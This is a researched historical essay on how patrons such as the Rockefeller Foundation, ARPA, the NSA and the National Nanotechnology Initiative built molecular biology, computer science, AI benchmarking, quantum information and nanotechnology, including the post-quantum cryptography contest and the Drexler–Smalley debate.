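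In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am attacked the standard view that the foundation had been central to the rise of molecular biology. García Deister (2011) summarizes the argument in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular*. The foundation paid to transfer techniques from physics to biology, which Abir-Am called a "colonization" of one science by another. This sped up the study of life at the molecular level. But the discipline of the 1960s needed a new combination of physical and biological knowledge, and Abir-Am considered the foundation's contribution to that more apparent than real. On this view, molecular biology succeeded more because of biological thinking than because of the instruments.

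The historians Edward Yoxen, John Fuerst, Olby and Ditta Bartels replied. Yoxen thought the foundation had influenced ideas as well as techniques, because its choice of problems and methods changed what biologists would accept as an explanation. Fuerst similarly held that physics had defined many of the new field's problems. Abir-Am answered that they were mistaking the foundation's philosophy for its grantmaking. Olby accepted that physicists' high status played a part but did not believe that the instrument users lacked biological ideas.

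The grants support parts of both positions. Abir-Am is right that Weaver chose projects largely because they applied a physical technique. But he also funded Beadle and Edward Tatum, who used bread mold to work out how genes control the chemical reactions in a cell. That major biological idea came from genetics. Yoxen's claim that the foundation steered biologists toward chosen problems seems too strong, since Weaver admitted in 1936 that much of the program's money had changed little. García Deister adds that when historians look back from a famous solution, such as the 1961 account of how bacteria switch genes on and off, they can easily imagine that somebody had set the problem in advance.

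Part of the disagreement is about what "molecular biology" means. Olby describes a broad version from the 1930s, which used new instruments to study the structure of large molecules, and a narrower one from the 1950s, which studied how DNA carries genetic information and how cells use it to make proteins. Weaver named and funded the broad one. Most researchers at the time thought that genes were made of protein, so it was natural to spend heavily on studying proteins.

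The evidence that pointed to DNA came from elsewhere. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that DNA could give bacteria a new trait that their descendants inherited. They worked at the Rockefeller Institute, which the same family had funded but which had long followed Flexner's policy of leaving scientists alone. Their success shows the value of funding some research outside a patron's plan, though one case does not prove that Flexner was right and Weaver wrong.

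The field's institutions also came late. The *Journal of Molecular Biology* appeared in 1959, eight years after the foundation's program closed, and a commercial publisher came up with the idea for it. Biochemists complained about rivals who were "practising without a licence". Francis Crick, who worked on DNA, said he called himself a molecular biologist because he was tired of explaining his mixture of sciences to clergymen who asked what he did. If a field needs its own journals, jobs and training, Abir-Am is right that the foundation did not build molecular biology. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* reports wide agreement on the more limited point that Weaver helped create the conditions for the field in the 1930s and 1940s.

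### Weaver's social aims

Kay (1993) argues in *The Molecular Vision of Life* that molecular biology grew in America because leading scientists and their sponsors worked systematically to direct research toward a shared vision of science and society.

Weaver's own words give this some support. In a February 1934 report, which Kohler quotes at length, he asked whether genetics could become good enough "to breed, in the future, superior men". He hoped that biology would bring sex under rational control and help to "rationalize human behavior", and he called the project a new science of man. These early aims would be hard to guess from the program's later work on proteins and DNA.

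Weaver was also asking for money in the worst years of the Depression. Some trustees doubted that civilization would survive long enough to benefit from basic research, and one wanted to spend much of the budget on studying crime. Weaver had good reason to promise social benefits, and Fosdick privately warned him against promising too much. By 1937 the foundation had moved hormones, nutrition and the biology of sex to its medical division. Weaver was relieved and used the freedom to press for more organic chemistry.

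Kay's argument therefore fits the program's first few years better than its later grants. The social aims helped Weaver win approval and probably influenced which subjects he started with. They are harder to see in a grant for an ultracentrifuge, although a sponsor can have large social hopes for technical work.

### Who paid for the double helix?

James Watson and Crick published their structure for DNA in April 1953. It consisted of two matching strands, which suggested how a cell could copy its genes. The discovery joined the two traditions that Kendrew described, because Watson came from the phage group and Crick from the British crystallographers.

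The British government's Medical Research Council was the main patron in Cambridge, where it ran the unit in the Cavendish Laboratory in which Crick worked. It also supported the biophysicists at King's College London whose X-ray photographs were essential to the model. Kohler notes that the council's secretary, Walter Fletcher, managed British research in much the same way as Weaver at about the same time. Watson held a fellowship from an American charity that fought polio.

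According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, Rockefeller money also paid for many of the Cambridge laboratory's assistants and for X-ray equipment. One of those assistants was the chemist Max Perutz, who began working on the structure of proteins long before anyone knew whether the work would succeed. The Medical Research Council later built its unit around Perutz and Kendrew. Gerard Pomerat, a Rockefeller science officer, visited on April 1, 1953, and recorded the excitement over Watson and Crick's work in a diary entry listed in the DNA Learning Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation funded Beadle's experiments*.

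The foundation contributed to the discovery only indirectly, and nobody at its New York office had planned it. It helped keep the Cambridge crystallographers going until a government took over their funding, and it supported Delbrück, whose group trained Watson. Without the foundation, they might have found other patrons, but there were few in the late 1930s.

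## How did military money build academic computer science?

The Rockefeller Foundation gave only $7,500 for the Dartmouth meeting on artificial intelligence, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council history of American government support for computing. In 1963 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had received $25 million by 1970.

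Military money on this scale quickly built a few outstanding research centers. The wider academic discipline also depended on a civilian agency, which brought computers and courses to many more universities, and on companies that wanted to hire the graduates.

### Computing before ARPA's computer office

The US government supplied roughly three-quarters of the money in computing in the 1950s, long before ARPA took an interest. The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, paid for early machines, conferences and the mathematics of numerical calculation, and some of its members helped found the Association for Computing Machinery in 1947. The Air Force spent at least $8 billion on SAGE, a computer network for spotting Soviet bombers. SAGE was out of date by the time it was finished, because missiles had become the greater threat. But by 1963 the company that wrote its software had trained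 more than 10,000 people, about 6,000 of whom had already left for other employers.

By the early 1960s, computing had machines, a professional society and thousands of programmers, but hardly any place of its own in universities. At the Carnegie Institute of Technology, for example, research on artificial intelligence began in the business school.

### Licklider's way of working

The government created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. In 1962 its director, Jack Ruina, set up the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). President Kennedy had asked for better command and control, the systems commanders use to follow events and give orders, and Ruina wanted the office to work on the basic computing problems behind them.

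Ruina chose the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider to run it. Licklider had argued in a 1960 paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis", that people and computers should work together directly, at a time when most people used computers for long numerical calculations. He justified the MIT project to the military as command and control, though he later said he had wanted interactive computing and a new way of thinking about computers. Ruina was busy with missile defense and mostly left him alone.

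A program manager at IPTO who liked an idea had to persuade only the head of the office and the director of ARPA, without sending the proposal to outside reviewers. The managers were usually researchers who had come to Washington for about two years, so they knew the subject and many of the people in it. Licklider left in July 1964, according to the list of directors in SNAC's *United States. Department of Defense. Information Processing Techniques Office*. He chose Ivan Sutherland, a young computer graphics researcher from MIT, as his successor. Robert Taylor and then Lawrence Roberts followed, and both kept to Licklider's general aims.

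Most of the money went to teams at a few universities, especially MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. Taylor could not remember ever funding an individual's work, and he thought such people could find support elsewhere. Project MAC, at MIT, had an annual budget of about $2.3 million, whereas Weaver's typical project grant had paid $6,700 a year. Contracts ran for several years, so graduate students could expect the money to last through their doctorates. The office also held yearly meetings where its contractors presented and argued over their results, and separate meetings for graduate students.

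The National Research Council points out that ARPA mainly made good use of contracting methods the military already had, and warns against giving management style too much credit. The Office of Naval Research also helped ARPA find people by giving researchers small contracts. ARPA could then pay for a much larger project if the work looked promising.

### What the money bought

IPTO's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. Its first big purchase was time-sharing, in which one computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. Sharing made economic sense because a large computer's power rose roughly with the square of its price, so a university that spent twice as much got about four times the computing power for its researchers to share.

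MIT already had a time-sharing system, designed with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main civilian funder of basic research. Project MAC started with that system and then built a larger one, MULTICS, with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. MULTICS eventually served 1,000 terminals, 300 of them at once. IBM had refused to modify its machines for the project, but the early results convinced it that it had to offer time-sharing too. By 1967, twenty companies were competing in a $20 million market.

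Under Sutherland the office put more money into computer graphics, and the University of Utah became one of the main places for it. Alan Kay's ARPA-supported thesis there described a computer that one person could own and use without becoming a programming expert. Taylor later recruited Kay to Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where they worked on the Alto, a forerunner of the personal computer.

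The office started the ARPANET so that its contractors, who had different computers in different cities, could share them. The network used packet switching, which cuts messages into small blocks and sends them separately. Paul Baran had thought of this in the United States in 1961, and Donald Davies did so independently in Britain in 1965. The network had four sites in 1970 and 23 a year later. Hardly anyone had expected people to use it so heavily for electronic mail.

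*DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* (Norberg, 1997) summarizes a history of the office that Norberg wrote with Judy O'Neill. Others had already started work on time-sharing when IPTO joined and sped it up. IPTO led the work on networks and laid the foundations of computer graphics, which companies developed further in the 1980s. Norberg gives the office the most credit for artificial intelligence, which "virtually owes its progress" to it. That is plausible, since IBM had supported AI early on, but an internal report from around 1960 advised the company against broad support for it.

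The National Research Council considers the benefits of federal research support difficult or impossible to quantify, partly because decades can pass between the research and a product. The Council relies on selected examples, most of them successes.

### Who built the departments?

Stanford and Carnegie founded computer science departments in 1965, and MIT followed in 1968. According to the National Research Council, only six departments in the United States and Canada granted doctorates in computer science or computer engineering in 1965, compared with 56 in 1975 and 148 in 1995. It also reports that American universities awarded 19 computer science doctorates in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995.

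Four patrons had a part in this:

| Patron | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research | Early machines, mathematics and conferences from the 1940s, and later small grants for untried ideas |
| ARPA | Large teams, shared computers and graduate students at a few universities from 1962 |
| National Science Foundation | $66 million for campus computing centers in 1958–1970, $12.3 million for training and curricula in 1968–1970, and grants to individuals at many universities |
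| Industry | Commercial computers, its own laboratories, and jobs for graduates |

Within two years of IPTO's creation, ARPA was giving more to computer science research than all other federal agencies combined. Its money supported many of the first doctoral students, some of whom went on to teach. In 1970, 58 of the 103 new doctoral graduates with known jobs stayed in academia. But ARPA did little to help graduates continue their research once they moved to universities outside its small group. The National Research Council sees an accidental benefit in this, because the graduates applied ARPA's methods to new, civilian problems.

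The NSF did more of the ordinary work of building a discipline. At first it bought campus computers mainly for physicists, chemists and other scientists who needed them for calculations. From 1968 it also paid universities to start computer science programs and sponsored conferences on what to teach in them. Students had good reason to enroll, since companies needed far more trained people than universities were producing.

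ARPA affected what computer scientists studied more than whether the discipline existed. Without ARPA, computer science departments would probably still have appeared in the 1960s and 1970s, because the NSF was already paying for the machines and companies wanted the graduates. But the departments would have had less to teach about networks, interactive computing and AI, and the best ones would have grown more slowly.

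### The costs of relying on ARPA

ARPA funded the same few universities year after year. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based partly on interviews and archives, describe Licklider's philosophy as "Fund people, not projects!" They quote Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher funded this way, who fondly remembered meetings at which 20 or 30 leading researchers helped ARPA plan its next year or two. He also knew that outsiders thought the system was highly political, with an "in" group of a few famous professors and their students.

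A small group of experts can choose well and still miss things. In the 1970s, Michael Stonebraker at Berkeley sought money for research on relational databases, which organize information in tables. ARPA and the Office of Naval Research both declined because the Defense Department was already supporting other database research. Two other military offices and the NSF funded the work instead, and relational databases became the dominant kind. The ARPANET also left out most computer science departments because it mainly served ARPA's contractors. In the early 1980s, the NSF set up a separate network, CSNET, for the departments that had been left out.

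Relying on the military became riskier during the Vietnam War. In 1969 Congress barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". The rule, named the Mansfield Amendment after its sponsor, was short-lived, but it pushed ARPA toward work that could be used sooner. (ARPA became DARPA, with a D for Defense, in 1972.) *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009) gives the example of the Information Sciences Institute in California, which opened in 1972 to pursue applications and got much of its early money from DARPA. Cybernetics, an older field that studied control and feedback, also lost military funds in this period.

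Some researchers could satisfy the new rule with paperwork. Feigenbaum recalled that he and his colleagues knew almost nothing about the military, and that DARPA's staff found their attempts to sound relevant so silly that the staff wrote the justifications for them. But the overall change was real, and defense funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975. Licklider found IPTO much less independent when he returned to run it in 1974, and the agency had trouble finding anyone to succeed him.

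The NSF made up for some of the military's cuts, so the field did much better in the 1970s than it would have with only one funder. The NSF's computing office raised its spending on basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, though it lost its education programs at about the same time. By 1977 the NSF was the largest federal funder of basic computer science research.

The top American AI centers escaped the worst of the 1970s funding cuts, although the field is supposed to have suffered especially badly. The timeline in *AI winter* lists DARPA cutbacks to academic AI research in 1973–74 and a large reduction in British AI research after a skeptical report by the mathematician James Lighthill. But the National Research Council finds that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". Researchers there did have to write more reports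 and show more practical results, and they felt constrained.

Speech recognition did take a serious cut. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, and planned a second five years. His advisers set a target of about 1,000 words, spoken by a few people in a quiet room. In 1976 a Carnegie system called HARPY came close to the target and may have exceeded it. Nobody could tell which, because DARPA and the researchers had not agreed on the details of the test beforehand. Some DARPA managers decided that the program had failed, and the agency canceled the second five years.

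### DARPA's return to AI in the 1980s

In 1983 DARPA asked Congress for $600 million for Strategic Computing, a program that relied heavily on AI. Japan had announced its own large computer project, and American officials feared losing the industry. Nearly half of the money went to companies. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of a history of the program, describes systems meant to appeal to each of the armed services: a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, software for managing naval battles, and robotic vehicles for the Army.

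DARPA also found a new way to share expensive equipment. Few universities could afford to manufacture their own computer chips, so from the early 1980s a service called MOSIS let researchers send in designs over the ARPANET. MOSIS combined many designs into one production run and returned finished chips in four to ten weeks, quickly enough for a student to design and test one within a term. The NSF took over its administration in 1982 and opened it to universities that didn't usually work with DARPA. By 1989, researchers at more than 360 institutions had used it.

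DARPA still had no reliable way to judge AI research. According to a history that Koch and Peterson cite, some of Strategic Computing's managers could not assess the technical work, and at meetings they watched for nervous speakers and bored listeners instead. In 1985 the program manager Allen Sears proposed a different way to judge research on speech recognition, which DARPA had given little funding since the 1970s. Each team would build a system to transcribe speech. The organizers would test all the systems on the same recordings, which the teams had not heard, and count the words each system got right. The best team would win the grant, but every team would have to explain its methods to the others. Researchers call this a shared task, or benchmarking.

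Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. A system from the company BBN narrowly beat a Carnegie system that followed hand-written rules. BBN's system used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for working out which words most probably produced a series of sounds. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical method won by a clear margin.

Two Carnegie students, James and Janet Baker, had already used the winning method in the speech program that DARPA canceled in 1976, but many linguists dismissed such methods as "dumb engineering". The contests produced a result that was hard to dispute. Faster computers and more recorded speech had also made the method work better by then, so the scoring only partly explains its success.

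Shared tasks also helped the field grow because laboratories could enter without a DARPA contract, as groups from AT&T, Cambridge University and France did. Teams learned from each contest which techniques worked best and soon adopted them. Researchers in language, vision and information retrieval took up shared tasks too, and conferences and companies began to run their own contests.

Benchmarking probably started in speech research because of the earlier argument over HARPY. The National Research Council says that argument led DARPA managers and researchers to agree on the later tests in advance. Koch and Peterson instead present benchmarking as a rescue from the "AI winter" of the late 1980s, when expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, disappointed investors and funders. The dates don't quite fit, because Sears proposed the method while Strategic Computing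 was still funding AI generously. The collapse of expert systems may explain why the rest of AI was willing to copy the method.

### Did scoring narrow the field?

The National Research Council noted in 1999 that DARPA's speech tests might have narrowed the range of methods researchers tried. Koch and Peterson make a much broader argument about benchmarking. They think it made AI research unusually fast, because researchers no longer had to agree on a theory of intelligence or wait years for a consensus about which work mattered. But it rewarded accuracy above everything else, including being able to explain how a system worked and limiting the data and electricity it needed. The safest way to get a good score was to improve the current winner slightly.

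To check this, they counted how many of 90,000 papers from leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 were about each of five approaches to AI. The number of papers on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, rose sharply in 2013. The numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the field shrank considerably.

Scoring by itself doesn't seem to have caused this. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that for about 25 years after the first contests, several kinds of statistical method did well and took turns being popular. The change came after a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a huge margin in 2012. Its designers had used graphics chips to train it on over a million labeled pictures. Large technology companies had the data, computers and money to take the same approach much further,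 and universities could not keep up. Benchmarks made the advantage obvious, but a method that improved so much with scale would probably have attracted most researchers anyway.

The researchers whom Koch and Peterson interviewed disagree about how much was lost. Some regret that theory and explanation now count for so little. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had already answered such complaints in 2017. He compared rejecting a method that works because there is no theory of it to looking for lost keys only under the street light. His reply is convincing if the aim is to build systems that perform well, but less so for anyone who also needs to know why a system behaves as it does, because researchers get no credit for finding that out in a contest scored on accuracy.

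## How were quantum information and nanotechnology built before their technology existed?

In the 1990s American agencies began to fund two fields whose most ambitious machines had not been built, whereas ARPA's computer scientists had computers to work on. Quantum information is the study of storing and processing information in single atoms, electrons or particles of light, and many of its researchers want to build a large quantum computer. Nanotechnology deals with structures a few billionths of a meter across. Its best-known early advocate hoped for machines that could build almost anything atom by atom.

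As of 2026, nobody has built that machine or a quantum computer large enough to break codes, yet both fields have had laboratories, jobs and steady funding for more than twenty years. Quantum computing took off after a mathematical proof that such a computer could break secret codes. Nanotechnology raised far more money on a broad promise, and much of that money went to chemistry and materials science already under way.

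### A proof about an imaginary machine

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. Fully describing 50 qubits takes about a quadrillion numbers, and every extra qubit doubles that. The physicist Richard Feynman argued in 1981 that ordinary computers would therefore struggle to simulate quantum systems, and proposed computers made of quantum parts. *The pre-history of quantum computation* traces similar ideas to Paul Benioff in the West and the mathematician Yuri Manin in the Soviet Union. In 1985 David Deutsch described a general-purpose quantum computer, partly because he thought it could test the "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics.

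A quantum computer would be faster only at some tasks. Measuring the qubits gives only one answer, so the programmer has to arrange the steps to make wrong answers cancel out, as waves can, and right ones reinforce each other. In the early 1990s, researchers knew how to do this only for contrived problems.

Peter Shor was a mathematician at Bell Laboratories when he discovered his quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (Shor, 2022), he recalls that his main clue came from a paper by Daniel Simon, which showed how a quantum computer could find the period of a function, the distance after which its values repeat. Shor was on the program committee of the conference that received Simon's paper and argued for accepting it, but the committee rejected it.

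Factoring a number also comes down to finding a period. To factor 15, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1 and then 2 again, so they repeat with a period of four. Raising 2 to half that period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. If the method fails, one starts again with a number other than 2. An ordinary computer would take far too long to find the period for a number hundreds of digits long, but Shor proved that a quantum computer could find it quickly.

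In April 1994 Shor solved a related problem, the discrete logarithm. He presented the result at a Bell Laboratories seminar and solved factoring later that week. Nearly all public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open network, depended on one of these two problems being too hard to solve.

### Could imperfect parts be good enough?

The physicist Rolf Landauer raised the main objection at a meeting that May: small disturbances from their surroundings can ruin qubits. Factoring a number of the size used in encryption would take about a billion steps, so each step seemed to need an accuracy of one part in a billion, which experimental physicists considered impossible. Spare copies can protect the data in an ordinary computer, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.

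Shor also found a way around this. His code spread the information in one qubit over nine, so that a computer could find and repair an error in any one of them without reading the information. He and Andrew Steane separately found a code that needed only seven qubits.

But the repairs also use faulty parts, so they have to remove errors faster than they add them. Shor's first scheme for this allowed much longer computations, though not unlimited ones. Two other groups removed the limit by putting error-correcting codes inside other error-correcting codes.

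Suppose that each operation fails with probability *p* and that the code can repair any single error. A protected operation then fails only if two parts go wrong together, which happens with probability roughly *c* × *p*², where *c* depends on the design. If *c* is 100 and *p* is 1 in 1,000, the failure rate falls to 1 in 10,000. Encoding everything a second time lowers it to 1 in a million, and a third time to 1 in 10 billion. Each round of encoding lowers the failure rate as long as *p* is below 1/*c*, which in this example is 1 in 100. Researchers call this value the threshold and the result the threshold theorem.

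Shor credits the theorem with "an outburst of research" into how to build the machines. The theorem gave experimenters a definite number to aim for instead of perfection, but it didn't prove that anyone could reach that number. Error correction also needs many qubits. Three rounds of the seven-qubit code use 343 physical qubits for each protected one, not counting the extra qubits that check for errors.

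### Intelligence agencies pay for mathematics

Government interest began before the threshold theorem. In the late spring of 1994, as news of Shor's result was spreading by email, Charles Clark organized a workshop for that August. Clark was a physicist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. In NIST's own history, he recalls that people from the intelligence agencies came, along with physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists.

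The physicist Artur Ekert explained the new ideas to atomic physicists at a conference in Boulder, Colorado, that summer. His talk prompted two theorists, Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller, to work out how to make a quantum computer from a row of trapped ions (electrically charged atoms) controlled by lasers. David Wineland's group at NIST was already trapping ions to build better atomic clocks. In December 1995 Wineland and Chris Monroe announced the first quantum logic gate based on individual qubits. They did this less than two years after Shor's proof, largely because they already had the lasers, traps and skills.

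The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, began funding quantum computing research in the mid-1990s. In Seffers's *National Security Drives Quantum Computer Research*, Barry Barker, the agency's technical director for quantum computing, calls the subject at that time "a purely mathematical conception". Barker says the agency funded the research because it protects the computers of the military and the intelligence services, so it had to know how likely a quantum computer was. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* dates the field's establishment to 1996, when the government publicly announced its funding, but describes its judgments as speculative.

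The Army Research Office handled university grants for the NSA and for ARDA, an office that funded research for the intelligence agencies. The Army Research Office's *Experimental and Theoretical Development of Quantum Computers* (2004), a call for proposals, offered four kinds of award:

| Award | Purpose | Usual size |
|---|---|---|
| Concept maturation | A team of theorists and experimenters develops one kind of qubit | $500,000 to $1 million a year for four years |
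| Innovative concept | One or two researchers explore a new kind of hardware | Under $300,000 a year for one to three years |
| Quantum algorithms | Theorists devise programs on the assumption that a working machine exists | Under $200,000 a year for up to three years |
| Graduate fellowship | A student with US citizenship joins a funded group | Under $50,000 a year for three years |

The large teams had to promise measurable results. If a team missed its milestones in the second year, the Army would pay only its students' expenses in the third, giving them time to find another group, and then end the project. These terms were much stricter than Licklider's way of funding people at ARPA.

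Applicants also had to link their milestones to ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004). Eighteen researchers, including Ekert and Wineland, had drawn up its first version in 2002. Their goal for 2007 was to control qubits and correct errors well enough to judge whether larger machines were possible. By 2012 they hoped for a quantum system too complex for ordinary computers to simulate. They unanimously refused to choose among competing kinds of hardware, because the best one "may not have even been invented yet".

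The field missed the 2012 goal by about seven years. Google announced the first serious attempt to meet it in 2019, and better methods on ordinary computers soon reduced Google's lead. TIME credits persistent funding from the NSA and the Defense Department with keeping research going through this slow period. In remarks reported by MeriTalk, the NSA's research director, Gil Herrera, traces most of the major advances to NSA funding and says the agency has supported "hundreds if not thousands" of doctoral students.

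Herrera has an obvious interest in saying so, and the NSA was not the only agency funding the field. *Quantum Information at NIST and the Federal Research Agenda* (Williams, 2004) lists programs at DARPA, the NSF, NASA and the Department of Energy. But Herrera's claim is more believable than most claims by funders, because few companies in the 1990s would have paid for a machine whose only well-known use was code-breaking, with no date for when it would be ready.

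Other funders paid for some of the permanent institutes where theorists worked. The NSF funded the Institute for Quantum Information at Caltech, which opened in 2000. Mike Lazaridis, a founder of the company that made the BlackBerry, gave $100 million to start the Perimeter Institute in Waterloo, Canada, which covers theoretical physics more broadly. He then helped found the Institute for Quantum Computing nearby. Singapore's government opened its Centre for Quantum Technologies in 2007 with Ekert as director. A theory institute suited a young field because it could hire people for life without committing to any particular hardware.

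Congress acted much later, passing the National Quantum Initiative Act in 2018. The act authorized $1.2 billion over five years, according to iTiger's *How Quantum Computing Could Become the Next Frontier in National Security*. The act also created a coordination office in the White House and directed money through the NSF and the Department of Energy. *Preparing for the quantum revolution* (2020) names five national laboratories that lead the department's new research centers.

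IBM had already put a small quantum computer online for anyone to use in May 2016. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) notes that companies and investors had been moving into the field for several years before the act. The law therefore enlarged a field that intelligence agencies had helped start more than twenty years earlier. Governments have since become more ambitious. In June 2026, President Trump signed orders calling for a research-grade machine by 2028. *Trump signs orders calling for a powerful quantum computer by 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports $2 billion in government grants to nine companies in exchange for shares in them.

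### A defense built before the threat

Shor's proof also gave cryptographers a reason to replace the vulnerable codes long before anyone could break them. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once a suitable quantum computer exists, so some secrets need the new codes before then.

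NIST asked for designs in December 2016. Researchers submitted 82, NIST accepted 69 for the first round, and cryptographers spent the next several years publicly trying to break one another's designs. In February 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both had already been through years of review. In August 2024 NIST published its first three standards. ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, are both based on lattices. SLH-DSA, also for signatures, uses older and better-understood mathematics.

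NIST's contest resembled DARPA's shared tasks in speech recognition, but no test score can prove that a code is secure. The best evidence of security is that many capable people have tried to break the code and failed, so NIST needed a contest that gave cryptographers credit for breaking their rivals' entries.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices in these codes have hundreds of dimensions. To break one of the codes, an attacker has to solve something like the problem of finding the grid point nearest to a given spot. This is easy on graph paper but seems to be extremely hard in so many dimensions.

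In 2026 AI models began to find new attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was still reviewing. According to CyberScoop, HAWK's keys would have to be twice as long to restore its security, which removes much of its appeal.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices written by an internal version of Claude. One describes a quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice that NIST's standards use, and the other three support the security of lattice codes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, finds that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. Even against the weakest versions, it would need far more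 than 2^1000 quantum operations.

A structured lattice is made of blocks of size *n*. For a fixed number of blocks, the attack takes about *n*^O(log *n*) steps, which grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. NIST's codes keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, so the attack does little to weaken them. The group expects improvements to the attack soon and recommends standards based on a wider range of mathematics. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards and that organizations should move to them faster.

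The NSA gave similar advice to the owners of military and classified networks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that officials had also learned of AI discoveries that affect some encryption now in use, though these pose no immediate and widespread threat. If NIST had waited for a working quantum computer before starting the contest, these organizations would have no tested replacements to adopt.

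### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in a speech at Caltech in January 2000. Congress wrote it into law with the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003. Some accounts confuse the two events. Muehlhauser, for example, says Bush created the initiative in 2003, but by then it had already been funded for three years.

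Its main organizer was Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the NSF who had started a small program on nanoparticles there in 1991. From 1996 Roco met with officials from other agencies to plan something larger. In March 1999 he had ten minutes to present the plan at the White House and asked for half a billion dollars a year. He later chaired the committee that coordinated the agencies, each of which kept control of its own money.

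Roco and his colleagues defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter) that have useful new properties because they are so small. This definition included catalysts, coatings, computer chips and a good deal of molecular biology, so nearly every science agency could contribute to the field and benefit from it.

The budget grew from about $464 million in 2001 to roughly $1.9 billion in 2010. In 2001 the NSF chose six universities for research centers, at a cost of about $65 million over five years. It later funded a network of university laboratories where visitors could use expensive equipment. The Department of Energy built five centers at its national laboratories. Four of the host laboratories (Argonne, Brookhaven, Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge) now also lead quantum centers.

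Much of the initiative was existing research under a new name. In 2000, the year before the initiative's first budget, the agencies counted about $270 million of their spending as nanotechnology. On those figures, they were already spending more than half of the 2001 total. In 2004 Joachim Schummer, a philosopher of chemistry, analyzed over 600 papers from journals with "nano" in their titles. Chemists mostly wrote with chemists and physicists with physicists, and Schummer concluded that these groups had little in common except the prefix. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 119 of the initiative's projects that agencies had listed as research on nanotechnology's risks, and found that 22 were mainly about something else.

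The budget still grew about fourfold in nine years, and relabeling can't account for new buildings and equipment. Schummer's papers also date from 2002 and 2003, before the centers could have changed many people's habits. Bettencourt and Kaiser's data, described earlier, show nanotechnology's authors merging into one large cluster, but a few co-authorships between chemists and physicists would be enough to put both groups in the same cluster. The initiative seems to have given a lot of money and equipment to several existing sciences, and made them a single field mainly for funding purposes.

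### Drexler and Smalley

The engineer Eric Drexler had made the word "nanotechnology" famous with a very different meaning. His 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, described "assemblers", tiny machines that would position molecules one at a time and bond them into almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected cheap manufacturing and great advances in medicine, but warned that self-copying machines could run out of control. He gave a detailed technical argument in *Nanosystems* in 1992.

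Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was the most prominent critic. He had read *Engines of Creation* and credited it with starting his interest in nanotechnology. But in a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would need a "finger" to guide every nearby atom, and there isn't room for that many fingers. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atoms they held would stick to them.

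Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold one reactive molecule and press it against the right spot, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. Living cells already contain machines, called ribosomes, that build proteins by bringing molecules together in a set order.

Smalley and Drexler continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said enzymes need water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water or enzymes. Smalley didn't believe mechanical pushing could control reactions, and he accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of runaway machines.

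Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. But this didn't show that assemblers would work, and Drexler had no experiment to settle the question. Ribosomes do build molecules, but only certain kinds, and under conditions that evolution has had a very long time to tune.

That same week Bush signed the nanotechnology act. An earlier House version had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's name for the idea, was feasible. The final law replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already did. The National Research Council, which published the study in 2006, considered Drexler's proposals anyway and found that nobody could reliably predict how fast such systems would run or how many errors they would make. It advised the government to fund people who could produce experimental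 demonstrations.

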